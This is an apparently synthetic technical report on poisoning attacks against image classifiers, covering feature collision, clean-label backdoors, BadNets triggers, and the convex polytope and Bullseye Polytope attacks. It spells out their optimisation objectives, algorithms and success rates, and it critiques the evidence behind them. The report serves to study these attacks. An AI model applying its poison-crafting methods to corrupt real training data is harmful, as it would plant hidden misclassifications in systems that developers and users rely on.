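# Feature-Collision and Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Image Classifiers: How They Work and How Much Risk They Pose

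## Poisoned training data: terms, attackers and training methods

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Feature-collision attacks and clean-label backdoor attacks are two forms that target image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "dog" and "fish". The attacker adds a few slightly altered pictures, called poison images, to the training data, each with the label a person would give it. The trained classifier behaves normally on almost every picture, but misclassifies one picture the attacker picked in advance, or any picture that carries a mark the attacker chose.

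Data poisoning predates modern image recognition. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoor attacks on image classifiers followed in 2017. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks using poison images that an honest expert would give the label the attacker wants.

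### How a classifier learns

The image classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are functions with up to millions of adjustable numbers called weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard account. The network receives a picture as a long list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list on. The last layer produces one score per class, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability.

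During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. The developer then checks the network's accuracy on a separate set of pictures, the validation set. An attacker can exploit both stages, because the algorithm fits whatever labelled pictures it gets, including those from strangers, and the developer's check can reveal only errors on pictures in the validation set.

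Researchers call all the layers before the last one the feature extractor. It turns each picture into a feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers in InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked. Each picture is then a point in feature space, the space of all such vectors. In a well-trained network, pictures of the same kind of thing mostly lie close together.

The last layer divides this space with flat boundaries. For each class c it computes a score w_c · z + b_c, where z is the feature vector, w_c the weights for that class and b_c a constant. The points where two classes have equal scores form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 2,048. Suppose a network has only two features, and the dog score is the first feature and the fish score is the second. It classifies a picture at (3, 1) as a dog and one at (1, 3) as a fish. Because the last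 layer uses only the features, it also classifies an obvious photograph of a dog as a fish if the photograph lands at (1, 3). If that photograph is in the training data with its correct label, "dog", the training algorithm has to move either the boundary or the point to fit it. Which of them it can move depends on how the victim trains the network.

### Three ways to train

In frozen-extractor transfer learning, the victim (the developer whose model the attacker wants to corrupt) takes a network already trained on a large dataset, keeps its feature extractor fixed and trains only a new linear classifier on top. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as common in industry when data are limited. Training moves the classifier's decision boundary but doesn't change any image's position in feature space, so an attacker with a copy of the extractor can compute exactly where a poison image will lie.

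End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a pre-trained network, but the victim retrains all its layers, so the images' features change along with the decision boundary. Training may then move a poison image's features back toward those of other images with the same label, undoing the attacker's placement.

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights and trains every layer on data that includes the poison images. The victim's feature extractor does not exist when the attacker makes those images, so the attacker has to find alterations that will still affect the model after a long training run from unknown initial weights.

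Papers name these arrangements inconsistently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses "fine-tuning" for the case in which the extractor stays unchanged. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the convex polytope attack, calls that same case "transfer learning" and contrasts it with "end-to-end training". *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), which refines that attack, counts both as transfer learning. A success rate for "transfer learning" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which layers the victim retrained.

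### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

An evasion attack alters the input at test time, for instance by adding faint noise to a picture so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. A poisoning attack alters the training data instead, which suits an attacker who cannot change the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails but can send mail that ends up in the filter's training data. Evasion is also difficult against a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, because the staff can stop visitors from wearing anything that might cause the system to misidentify them.

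Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, lowers a model's overall accuracy, so ordinary performance checks usually catch it. Targeted poisoning, which includes feature-collision and clean-label backdoor attacks, changes the output for a few chosen inputs. It leaves overall accuracy roughly unchanged, so validation tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Some targeted attacks use a trigger, which is a patch, pattern or object that the attacker adds to a picture at test time. A triggerless attack aims at one particular test picture, called the target image, which the attacker never alters. A backdoor attack trains the model to output a chosen class whenever the trigger is present, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and the test input. NIST knows of no other class of attack that requires both. In return, one backdoor can work on many pictures, including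 some taken after the attacker made the poison images. Triggerless attacks are limited to a single picture partly by convention. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) benchmarked both kinds of attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and noted that a triggerless attack could equally aim at a collection of images.

Clean-label work set out to improve on BadNets, a backdoor attack that uses mislabelled images. Gu and colleagues stamped a mark on copies of some training images and changed their labels to the class they wanted the model to output. For handwritten digits, the mark was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the originals. For US traffic signs, it was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, and marked stop signs were labelled "speed limit". The attack succeeds if a network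 trained on both the original and the marked images classifies unmarked signs correctly but classifies marked stop signs as "speed limit". BadNets assumes a very powerful attacker, a firm that the user has hired to train the model. The firm can change the data, the labels, the training settings or the weights themselves, as long as the finished model passes the user's validation test.

Someone who only contributes data has no such freedom, and a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign is easy to spot. Clean-label backdoors don't need a false label. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes the method as collecting images that already belong to the attacker's target class and adding the trigger to them. NIST considers this attacker more realistic, though the method typically needs more poisoned images.

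Triggerless attacks are technically difficult only because of the clean-label rule. Shafahi and colleagues observe that an attacker who controlled the labels could add the target image itself to the training data under the wrong label and rely on the network to memorise it. Under the clean-label rule, the attacker instead needs an image that looks like one class to a person but for which the feature extractor computes features resembling another class.

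### What the attacker knows and can do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their capabilities, meaning what they can alter rather than only observe. The attacks covered here nearly always aim for a specific wrong output, so an attack with that goal fails if the model misclassifies the target image as anything else.

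Attackers' knowledge varies much more. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network fully, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows only the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and a black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights. Aghakhani and colleagues use "grey-box" and "black-box" in these senses, but NIST defines the terms differently. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who knows the model but not the data is grey-box. Under NIST's definitions, the attacker in *Poison Frogs!* is grey-box, although Zhu and colleagues describe the same attack as white-box.

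Attackers who don't have the victim's network train or download surrogate models to stand in for it. They make poison images that succeed against the surrogates and hope the images also succeed against the victim's model. The extent to which they do is called transferability. Evasion attackers can use surrogates too, but their victim's model is already trained, so its decision boundaries are fixed. In a poisoning attack, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the victim has yet to train the model, and the poisoned data will shift the boundary.

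Even black-box experiments tend to assume that the attacker has some information about the victim's data. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect training data similar to the victim's. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues let the attacker know the data behind the victim's feature extractor. A triggerless attacker must also have the target image beforehand, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues say earlier work left unstated. They add that an attack built for one test image should not be expected to work on other images of the same class.

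Most clean-label papers assume an outsider who can get pictures into the training data but cannot control their labels. Shafahi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both describe an attacker who posts poison images on the web. A scraping program collects them, labellers uninvolved in the attack give them their obvious labels, and a developer trains on the result. This is somewhat plausible because modern datasets can be too large to inspect carefully. Open Images, one of the examples that Schwarzschild and colleagues cite, holds about 9 million samples. But the attacker has to rely on the scraper finding the images, on the images surviving any later selection, and on the labeller choosing the planned class. A typical laboratory experiment skips these steps and starts with the poison images already in the training set under the right labels.

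### Three numbers in every experiment

The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital pictures usually store colour as values from 0 to 255. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose a limit of 8/255 for their benchmark, which allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would judge that the picture still looks clean, and papers set it differently. The main method of Shafahi and colleagues has no such limit. It penalises the total change to the picture instead, so a single pixel's value can change a lot.

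The poisoning budget is the number of training images that the attacker may alter, given as a count or as a share of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow 25 poison images in a set of 2,500 for transfer learning. For training from scratch, they allow 500 in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Both budgets are 1%, but the second requires twenty times as many poison images, so a percentage should be reported with the size of the dataset.

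The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of pictures with the trigger, for which the model outputs the class the attacker wanted. For triggerless attacks, the rate estimates the chance that an attempt works. If a researcher attacks 100 target images, training a fresh model each time, and 30 of the models output the wanted class, the rate is 30%. For backdoor attacks, the rate measures how reliably one particular model responds to the trigger. If a researcher shows a backdoored model 1,000 pictures with the trigger and it outputs the wanted class for 300 of them, the rate is also 30%.

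Measured success rates are also less precise when they come from fewer trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues compute the standard error of a success rate p over N trials as √(p(1−p)/N). For a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 trials and 8.4 with 30.

### "Target" and "base"

The terms "target" and "target class" have no settled meaning in this literature. Shafahi and colleagues use "target" for the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and "base class" for the class the model should wrongly output. Backdoor papers often use "target" for that output class. Zhu and colleagues use "target class" for both the wrong output class and the target image's true class. This report uses each of the terms below in only one sense.

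| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Target image | The single test image that a triggerless attack wants misclassified | "Target instance" (Shafahi and colleagues) |
| Base image | The ordinary image from which the attacker makes a poison image | "Base instance" (Shafahi and colleagues) |
| Intended class | The wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output | "Base class" (Shafahi and colleagues), "target label" (*NT-ML*) |
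| Source class | The true class of the images to which a backdoor attacker later adds the trigger | "Target class" (Schwarzschild and colleagues) |

### Kinds of evidence

The inventors' own experiments can show that an attack works under conditions they chose. Independent comparisons run several attacks through the same test and show how much the original results depended on those conditions. Tests on unfamiliar networks, or on a new photograph of the same object, help show how much the attacker must know in advance. Defence experiments test whether a developer can stop an attack by filtering the data or changing the training, and how many good pictures or how much accuracy the developer loses by doing so.

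Finding out whether anyone could get poison images into a real dataset requires measuring how organisations collect their data. Surveys of practitioners can show who has access to training data inside companies; Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about this. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, a literature survey by Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026), compares 18 methods, showing what researchers have tried and what each method assumes. Incident reports are the only source of evidence on whether anyone has carried out such an attack outside research, and they cover only the attacks that someone noticed.

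## Feature collision: making one image look like another to the network

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision, a triggerless attack, in *Poison Frogs!* Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a fish, the target image, as "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, the base image, and changes its pixels slightly until the feature extractor computes almost the same feature vector for it as for the fish. A person would still label the altered photograph "dog". The two images now lie at nearly the same point in feature space, which is the collision, so a classifier that learns to output "dog" for the altered photograph will probably also output "dog" for the fish.

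### The objective and the algorithm

Let f(x) be the feature vector of an image x, t the target image and b the base image. The poison image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target image. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the base image, multiplied by a constant β. A large β keeps x close to the base image but makes its features match the target's less closely.

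The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates two steps. The forward step computes the gradient of the feature distance, the direction in pixel space that increases the distance fastest. It then moves the image a short way in the opposite direction, giving x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖², where λ is the step size. The backward step pulls the result toward the base image by taking a weighted average of the two, (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ). The attacker needs the extractor's weights to compute the gradient, but not the victim's training data.

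A toy example shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose an image has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the extractor computes a single feature, x₁ + 20x₂. The base image is (0, 0), with feature 0, and the target image is (1, 0), with feature 1. With β at 0.25, the attacker minimises (x₁ + 20x₂ − 1)² + 0.25(x₁² + x₂²), and the best poison image is about (0.0025, 0.050). Its feature is 0.999, but it has moved only 0.05 from the base image, a twentieth of the distance to the target. Almost all of that movement is along x₂, where the base and target images don't differ. If the feature were x₁ alone, the best poison image would be (0.8, 0), which is most of the way to the target and still has a feature of only 0.8. A collision takes only a small change when the extractor is very sensitive to some direction in pixel space, because the attacker can move the image in that direction and change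 little else.

Real networks have many such directions. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one photograph so that a network's internal representation of it matched that of an unrelated photograph. They tried more than 20,000 pairs. In 99.9% of pairs, with no pixel value changing by more than 5 out of 255, the alteration brought the first photograph's representation at least 20% closer to the second's. With a limit of 10, the network assigned the second photograph's class to 95 of 100 altered photographs. Sabour and colleagues were studying how networks represent images, and they showed the altered pictures to networks that were already trained, whereas feature collision puts such pictures into the training data.

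### Why retraining moves the boundary

When the feature extractor is frozen, training can move only the decision boundary. A classifier trained on clean data would label the poison image "fish" because its features lie among those of fish images. But the poison image is labeled "dog" in the training data, so training moves the boundary until the image falls on the dog side. The target image has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Since the target isn't in the training data, the loss function has no term that penalizes misclassifying it.

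Suppose the boundary in the toy case starts at 0.5, with the intended class below it. The poison image has a feature of 0.999 and the intended class's label, so training has to raise the boundary above 0.999. The target image, whose feature is 1, is still classified correctly only if the boundary stops between 0.999 and 1. With thousands of features instead of one, the boundary can also tilt, so that the poison image and its close neighbours fall on the intended class's side while most other images stay on the side where they were.

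### One poison image against a frozen extractor

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, which they used as a fixed extractor. They trained a new last layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They then added one poison image, retrained the last layer from random weights and classified the target image. They ran this 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target. Every attack succeeded, and the model gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test photographs, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst, which a developer would be unlikely to notice.

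To check this explanation, they compared the last layer's weights with and without the poison image. The boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. That fits the explanation, but the figure is hard to interpret without the angle between two classifiers trained on clean data from different random weights, which isn't in the paper. Those classifiers might also differ by several degrees, because many boundaries can perfectly separate 1,800 points in 2,048 dimensions.

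The paper does give a reason not to expect 100% success elsewhere. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit to 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate pictures, some choice of weights fits every example, so training was bound to put the poison image on the intended side of the decision boundary. If the victim had 50,000 examples and the same 2,048 weights, training might leave the poison image misclassified, and the attack would fail. Shafahi and colleagues also succeeded on all 100 targets when they added cats as a third class. However, that version still had more weights (6,144) than examples (about 2,700), so it doesn't show whether the attack works when examples outnumber weights.

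Theory offers some support for the idea that one example can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example suffices, with high probability, to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. But that attacker also adds a patch to the test input, so the proof doesn't cover attacks on an unmodified target image.

The dog-and-fish task came from an earlier attack. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate how a small change to one training example would change the model's loss on a given test image. They took a training picture, shifted its pixels in the direction that most increased the loss on the target image, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. By altering one of the 1,800 training pictures, they flipped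 the model's output on 335 (57%) of the 591 test images it had classified correctly. With two altered pictures they flipped 77%, and with ten, all but one. They could also attack several targets at once, and a single altered picture flipped the output on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. The pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class, while the features moved by about the full average distance in feature space, much as in the toy case.

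Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with this 57%, but the two experiments differ in more than the method. Koh and Liang altered an existing training picture, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Koh and Liang also allowed only changes that left the picture's 8-bit representation the same. Taken literally, that means the changes would disappear when pixel values were rounded to the whole numbers in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who posted the picture online would be posting the original. The main experiment in *Poison Frogs!* had no fixed limit on pixel changes. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer called the comparison somewhat misleading for this reason.

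An experiment in an appendix partly answers that objection. The attack on the frozen extractor still succeeded every time when every pixel stayed within 2/255 of the base image. Shafahi and colleagues describe 2/255 as Koh and Liang's limit, although Koh and Liang state a stricter rule. The 2/255 limit is still much stricter than the 8/255 in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, and few people would see so small a change.

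### Why end-to-end training resists

A single poison image fails when the victim retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down AlexNet, an older network design, pretrained on clean data. The target image was an airplane and the base image was a frog. Before retraining, the algorithm had made the poison frog overlap with the airplane in feature space. After retraining, the poison frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes had not moved.

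In the toy case, the victim can retrain the factor of 20 as well as the boundary. If training reduces the factor to 0, the poison image's feature drops from 0.999 to 0.0025, while the target image's feature stays at 1. The boundary can then stay at 0.5 with both images on the correct side. In the real network, the collision depended on flaws in the early layers, and training on a correctly labelled poison image corrected them. Developers use the same effect on purpose in adversarial training, which defends against evasion attacks by training a network on altered images with the right labels.

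To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target image into each base image before running the algorithm, a step they call watermarking. The base image b becomes γt + (1 − γ)b, where t is the target image and γ is its opacity, usually 30%. A network can learn to ignore an arbitrary faint pattern, but the blend contains some of the shapes and colours that the network uses to recognise the target image.

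They also used many poison images, each made from a different base image. To keep the target image in its own class, the network had to learn features that separate it from all the poison images at once, and this fairly small network often failed to do so. When it failed, training pulled the target image's features into the intended class along with those of the poison images. The last layer's boundary again moved by only fractions of a degree. Unlike the attack on the frozen extractor, which shifts the boundary past the target image, this attack works by changing the target image's features until they fall on the other side.

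With 50 poison images, which is 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, about 60% of attacks made the model classify a bird as a dog. The success rate rose with the number of poison images and fell when the blend was fainter. Each of these rates comes from 30 trials, so the standard error on 60% is about 9 percentage points. Attacks meant to make the model classify airplanes as frogs succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean model classified correctly with the least confidence. An attacker with a choice of targets would sensibly pick one of these 50. But the 17-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, if the 53% also comes from 30 trials.

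Shafahi and colleagues then removed one part of the attack at a time. The attack failed when all 50 poison images came from the same base image, when they skipped the optimisation, and when they left out the blend. They show this for only one airplane image. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), whose paper *MetaPoison* shares two authors with *Poison Frogs!*, later called the blend critical to the original result and also found that the attack failed without it.

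Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this experiment wasn't transfer learning in the usual sense, because the victim fine-tuned its network on the same CIFAR-10 images it had used for pre-training, with the poison images added. A developer normally fine-tunes because the new task has different data. The network was also weak, with 74.5% accuracy on clean test images. Huang and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for feature collision against victims that trained from scratch.

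### Are the blended images still clean?

A 30% blend is a large change by the standards of this field. If a pixel has the value 200 in the base image and 50 in the target image, the blended value is 155, a change of 45. The blend alone stays within a limit of 8/255 only where the two images differ by less than 27.

The clean-label rule concerns what a labeller would call the picture, so a frog with a faint airplane over it may still pass as a frog. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% blend is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's small images, and that a 50% blend is noticeable. They concede that their poison frogs don't always look clean, and that the dogs with a bird blended in look better. Their main defence is that a labeller doesn't know the target image and is unlikely to see all the poison images side by side. That is reasonable for someone labelling thousands of scattered pictures,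 but less so for someone who looks through the frogs as a group, since 50 of them would contain the same faint airplane. The paper prints many of the images but reports no test with labellers.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, write that a person will still give the blended image the base image's label if the opacity is "sufficiently low", but they don't say how low. Even without blending, the penalty on pixel distance doesn't guarantee a clean picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the end-to-end attack, they described the cat in one of the poison images as unrecognisable.

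Other collisions seem harder to see. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used feature collision to corrupt the human-preference data that developers use to tune image generators, and reported that the altered images still looked harmless. That was a different task, so the result doesn't settle whether a labeller would notice a 30% blend.

*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) separates a clean label from a clean sample, which is a stricter standard, and notes that a handwritten 0 covered in noise is still obviously a 0. A clean sample must, among other conditions, contain no feature information taken from a target image. Every feature-collision image fails this condition because the attack works by copying the target's features. The distinction matters for defence because a labeller can check only the label, but a program that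 examines features might find the collision.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest including the target openly, though they did not test this. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects but have one label, so an attacker could put the airplane in the sky behind the frog. To make a face-recognition system misidentify Bob as Alice, the attacker could add Bob to group photographs in which Alice appears. The labels would be correct and nothing would look faint or distorted.

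### How far the original results reach

The frozen-extractor experiment is strong evidence about a narrow question. If the 1,099 targets were a random sample, having no failures among them would put the true failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to new photographs of dogs and fish, against InceptionV3, with 1,800 clean training pictures. More trials with this setup would not show how often the attack fails against a different network or with a larger training set.

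The experiments also can't show how much of the drop from 100% to 60% comes from retraining all the layers, because the end-to-end test used a different network, a different dataset, ten classes instead of two and far more training images. A reviewer asked for both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 and, after reading the authors' reply, still considered the paper's claims about the difference too speculative. The plots of features before and after retraining support the proposed mechanism, at least in the small AlexNet, but they don't isolate its effect on the success rate.

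Showing that an attack works in a setting its inventors chose is enough to prove that it is possible. A single reliable counterexample refutes the idea that correct labels make training data safe, which a developer might have believed before 2017. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticize how researchers had tested these attacks, but still credit proof-of-concept papers with showing the danger of large unchecked datasets. Estimating how often the attack would succeed against developers in general requires testing it on a sample of the networks, datasets and training methods they use, and *Poison Frogs!* covers only two networks and two datasets.

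The assumption that most favoured the attacker was full knowledge of the extractor. Shafahi and colleagues argue, plausibly, that many developers download the same few pre-trained networks, and researchers still make this assumption. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, includes feature collision among its test attacks and gives the attacker the extractor that the victim will fine-tune. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to create the collision in a surrogate model, and Zhu and colleagues observe that two images close together in one extractor's feature space may be far apart in another's.

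## Convex polytope attacks: surrounding the target image in feature space

A collision made in surrogate models will at best put the poison image near the target image in the victim's feature space. Zhu and colleagues use two drawings to show why that may not be enough. Each shows labelled points on a plane, divided by a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on both sides. In the first drawing, two poison images are the closest points to the target, but the boundary still passes between them and the target, so the target keeps its correct class. In the second, the line segment joining the two poison images passes close to the target. A straight boundary can then hardly put both poison images on the intended side without putting the target there too, even if the poison images are further from the target than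 before.

In a convex polytope attack, the attacker makes several poison images and tries to surround the target with them in feature space, instead of making each one collide with it.

Zhu and colleagues also criticized feature collision because it can leave the target visible in the poison images. It pushes every entry of each poison image's feature vector toward the target's, in every surrogate model at once, and the easiest way to do that is often to add visible parts of the target to the image. When they attacked a photograph of a fish with poison images made from photographs of hooks, feature collision left a visible fish tail in one image and almost a whole fish in another. The hooks altered with the convex polytope attack showed no obvious fish. That comparison covers five poison images for one target, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

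### The condition for a guaranteed misclassification

A convex combination of points is a weighted average in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them, and those of three points form a filled triangle. For any number of points, the shape is a convex polytope.

Let p₁, …, pₖ be the feature vectors of the poison images and q the feature vector of the target image. Proposition 1 in Zhu and colleagues' paper says that two statements are equivalent:

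1. Every linear classifier that assigns all of p₁, …, pₖ to the intended class also assigns q to it.
2. q is a convex combination of p₁, …, pₖ.

The second statement implies the first. Define the intended class's lead over another class as its score minus that class's score. Both scores are linear, so the lead at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of the leads at those points. If the lead is positive at every poison image, it is therefore positive at q. This holds for every other class, so the classifier assigns q to the intended class.

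For the other direction, suppose q lies outside the polytope. The task is to find a linear classifier that gets every poison image "right" and still keeps the target out of the intended class. Let u be the point of the polytope closest to q, and let

g(z) = (u − q) · (z − u)

At the target, g equals −‖u − q‖², which is negative. At a poison image p, g can't be negative. If it were, a short step from u toward p would lead to a point closer to q, and that point would still be in the polytope, although u was supposed to be the closest. So g is at least 0 at every poison image, and a boundary where g = −½‖u − q‖² has all of them on one side and the target on the other. (The printed proof says that the squared distance has zero slope at u in the direction of p. In general the slope is only zero or more, but the proof needs nothing stronger.)

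Suppose three poison images have features (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, −2), and the target is at (0, 0). Each poison image is at least 2 away from the target, but the target is inside their triangle because it is the average of the three. Suppose also that a linear classifier outputs the intended class when the score x + y + 4 is positive. The poison images score 3, 7 and 2, and the target scores 4, which is their average. Any linear classifier that gives all three poison images positive scores must also give the target a positive score, because the target's score is always the average of theirs.

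If a single poison image at (0.5, 0) replaces the three, the vertical line x = 0.25 separates it from the target, even though it is four times closer than the nearest of the three. The construction in the proof produces this line.

Five points span at most four dimensions, so in a real feature space of 2,048 dimensions their polytope has no thickness in the remaining directions. Even if the target lies exactly inside it for a surrogate model, it will almost never do so for a network with different weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that the attack doesn't need exact containment. Suppose the victim's classifier still gives the intended class to anything within some distance ρ of the right spot. A collision requires the target to be within ρ of the nearest poison image, while a polytope attack only requires it to be within ρ of any point in the polytope, which is a larger region. Surrounding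 the target therefore gives the attacker more room for error on an unfamiliar network, but it no longer guarantees success.

### Searching for the images

The attacker has m surrogate models with feature extractors f₁, …, fₘ, and wants k poison images x₁, …, xₖ that surround the target image t in all of them. The attack minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where i runs over the surrogates and j over the poison images. For each surrogate, the weights cᵢⱼ must be zero or more and add up to 1. The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a point in the polytope. Dividing by the target's squared length stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each pixel must also stay within the perturbation limit, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25/255, three times the limit in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark.

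Each surrogate network has its own weights for combining the poison images' features, so the target may sit near one corner of the polytope in one network and near a different corner in another, as long as the same poison images surround it in both.

The images and the weights depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them. In each round it:

- holds the images fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate, by taking gradient steps and moving the result back to the nearest set of valid weights;
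- holds the weights fixed and changes all the images by one gradient step;
- clips any pixel that has moved beyond the limit.

Zhu and colleagues altered five photographs of ships so that a model fine-tuned on 500 pictures would classify a chosen photograph of a frog as a ship. They made these poison images using 18 surrogate networks and up to 4,000 rounds of optimization. When the feature extractor was frozen, the attack generally worked more often than feature collision on networks whose weights the attacker did not know.

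### When the victim retrains every layer

Proposition 1 is about linear classifiers on fixed features, so it doesn't apply to victims who fine-tune the network end to end. When Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target only in the last layer's features, the attack almost never succeeded against these victims.

They responded by surrounding the target at several depths of the network. They cut each surrogate into blocks, separated by the pooling layers that shrink the image, and summed the objective over every block's output. They give two reasons this should help. First, features from earlier layers separate the classes less cleanly, so the target is more likely to lie away from the rest of its class there. Second, a network cut off at several depths acts like several different networks, which makes the set of surrogates more varied. The change raised the success rate above 60% on victims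 that shared an architecture with a surrogate, which supports the method, though the two reasons remain unproven.

### A victim who fits every poison image

Even with a frozen extractor, the guarantee also requires the victim's classifier to assign every poison image to the intended class. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational" victim who trains until the model fits all its training data, reasoning that accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss levels off. In their experiments, they chose training settings that would make the victim's model overfit.

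Aghakhani and colleagues later tested this assumption on the same 500-picture task with a frozen extractor. When the convex polytope attack used ten poison images, the victim models assigned only 85% of them to the intended class, so on average one or two of the ten went to another class. The attack still succeeded 51% of the time. When the assumption fails, success is no longer guaranteed but is still possible, because the target's lead is a weighted average of the poisons' leads and can stay positive even if one of them is negative.

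### Bullseye Polytope

The convex polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope. Suppose the poison images are at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, −4), with the target again at (0, 0). The target lies on the edge between the first two, with weights ½, ½ and 0. The objective is zero, so further optimization doesn't move the poison images. But if the victim's extractor places the target slightly higher, at (0, 0.1), a horizontal line at 0.05 separates it from all three poison images.

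Aghakhani and colleagues identified this flaw and proposed a simple fix, which they called Bullseye Polytope. They stopped searching for weights and set every one to 1/k. The attack then minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

under the same pixel limit, which draws the target toward the average of the poison images. In the example, that average is (0, −1.33), so the objective isn't zero and the images keep moving. If each one moves up by 1.33, the target ends up at the centre, and it would have to shift by about 1.2 even in the most favourable direction to leave the triangle.

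Equal weights also make the attack less dependent on any one poison image. Suppose the victim's classifier gets one of three poison images wrong, so that the intended class's leads on them are −1, 3 and 3. If the misclassified image has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the target's lead is −0.2 and the attack fails. With equal weights, the lead is 1.67 and the attack succeeds.

Bullseye Polytope looks like the convex polytope attack with the weights fixed at equal values, and any set of images that brings its objective to zero also brings the convex polytope objective to zero. But the convex polytope algorithm is unlikely to find those images. It starts with equal weights, but its weight-finding step gives more weight to whichever poison images are already closest to the target, so the weights become uneven right away. Aghakhani and colleagues tracked this with entropy, which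 for five weights is highest, at 2.32 bits, when all are equal. In the convex polytope attack it settled at about 1.70 bits, slightly more than an even split among three images would give.

Bullseye Polytope weights the poison images equally and pulls their average toward the target in feature space, while feature collision on several surrogates pulls each poison image toward the target separately. Zhu and colleagues described that version of feature collision as their own objective with all weights fixed at 1/k, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong. For the triangle in the first example, the average of the poison images is exactly on the target, so the equal-weight objective is zero, but the squared distances that feature collision would try to shrink add up to 14.

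### Is it the centring that helps?

Bullseye Polytope both fixes the weights and makes them equal. Fixing them might help by itself, for example by giving the poison images a steadier goal to move toward. To separate the two effects, Aghakhani and colleagues also ran the attack with nine sets of fixed weights that were positive but unequal. Success generally rose with the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal. The trend was clearest on victim models whose architectures differed from all the surrogates'. This is good evidence that centring helps, since only the weights differed between versions. However, it comes from a single pair of classes, with frogs as the targets and "ship" as the intended class.

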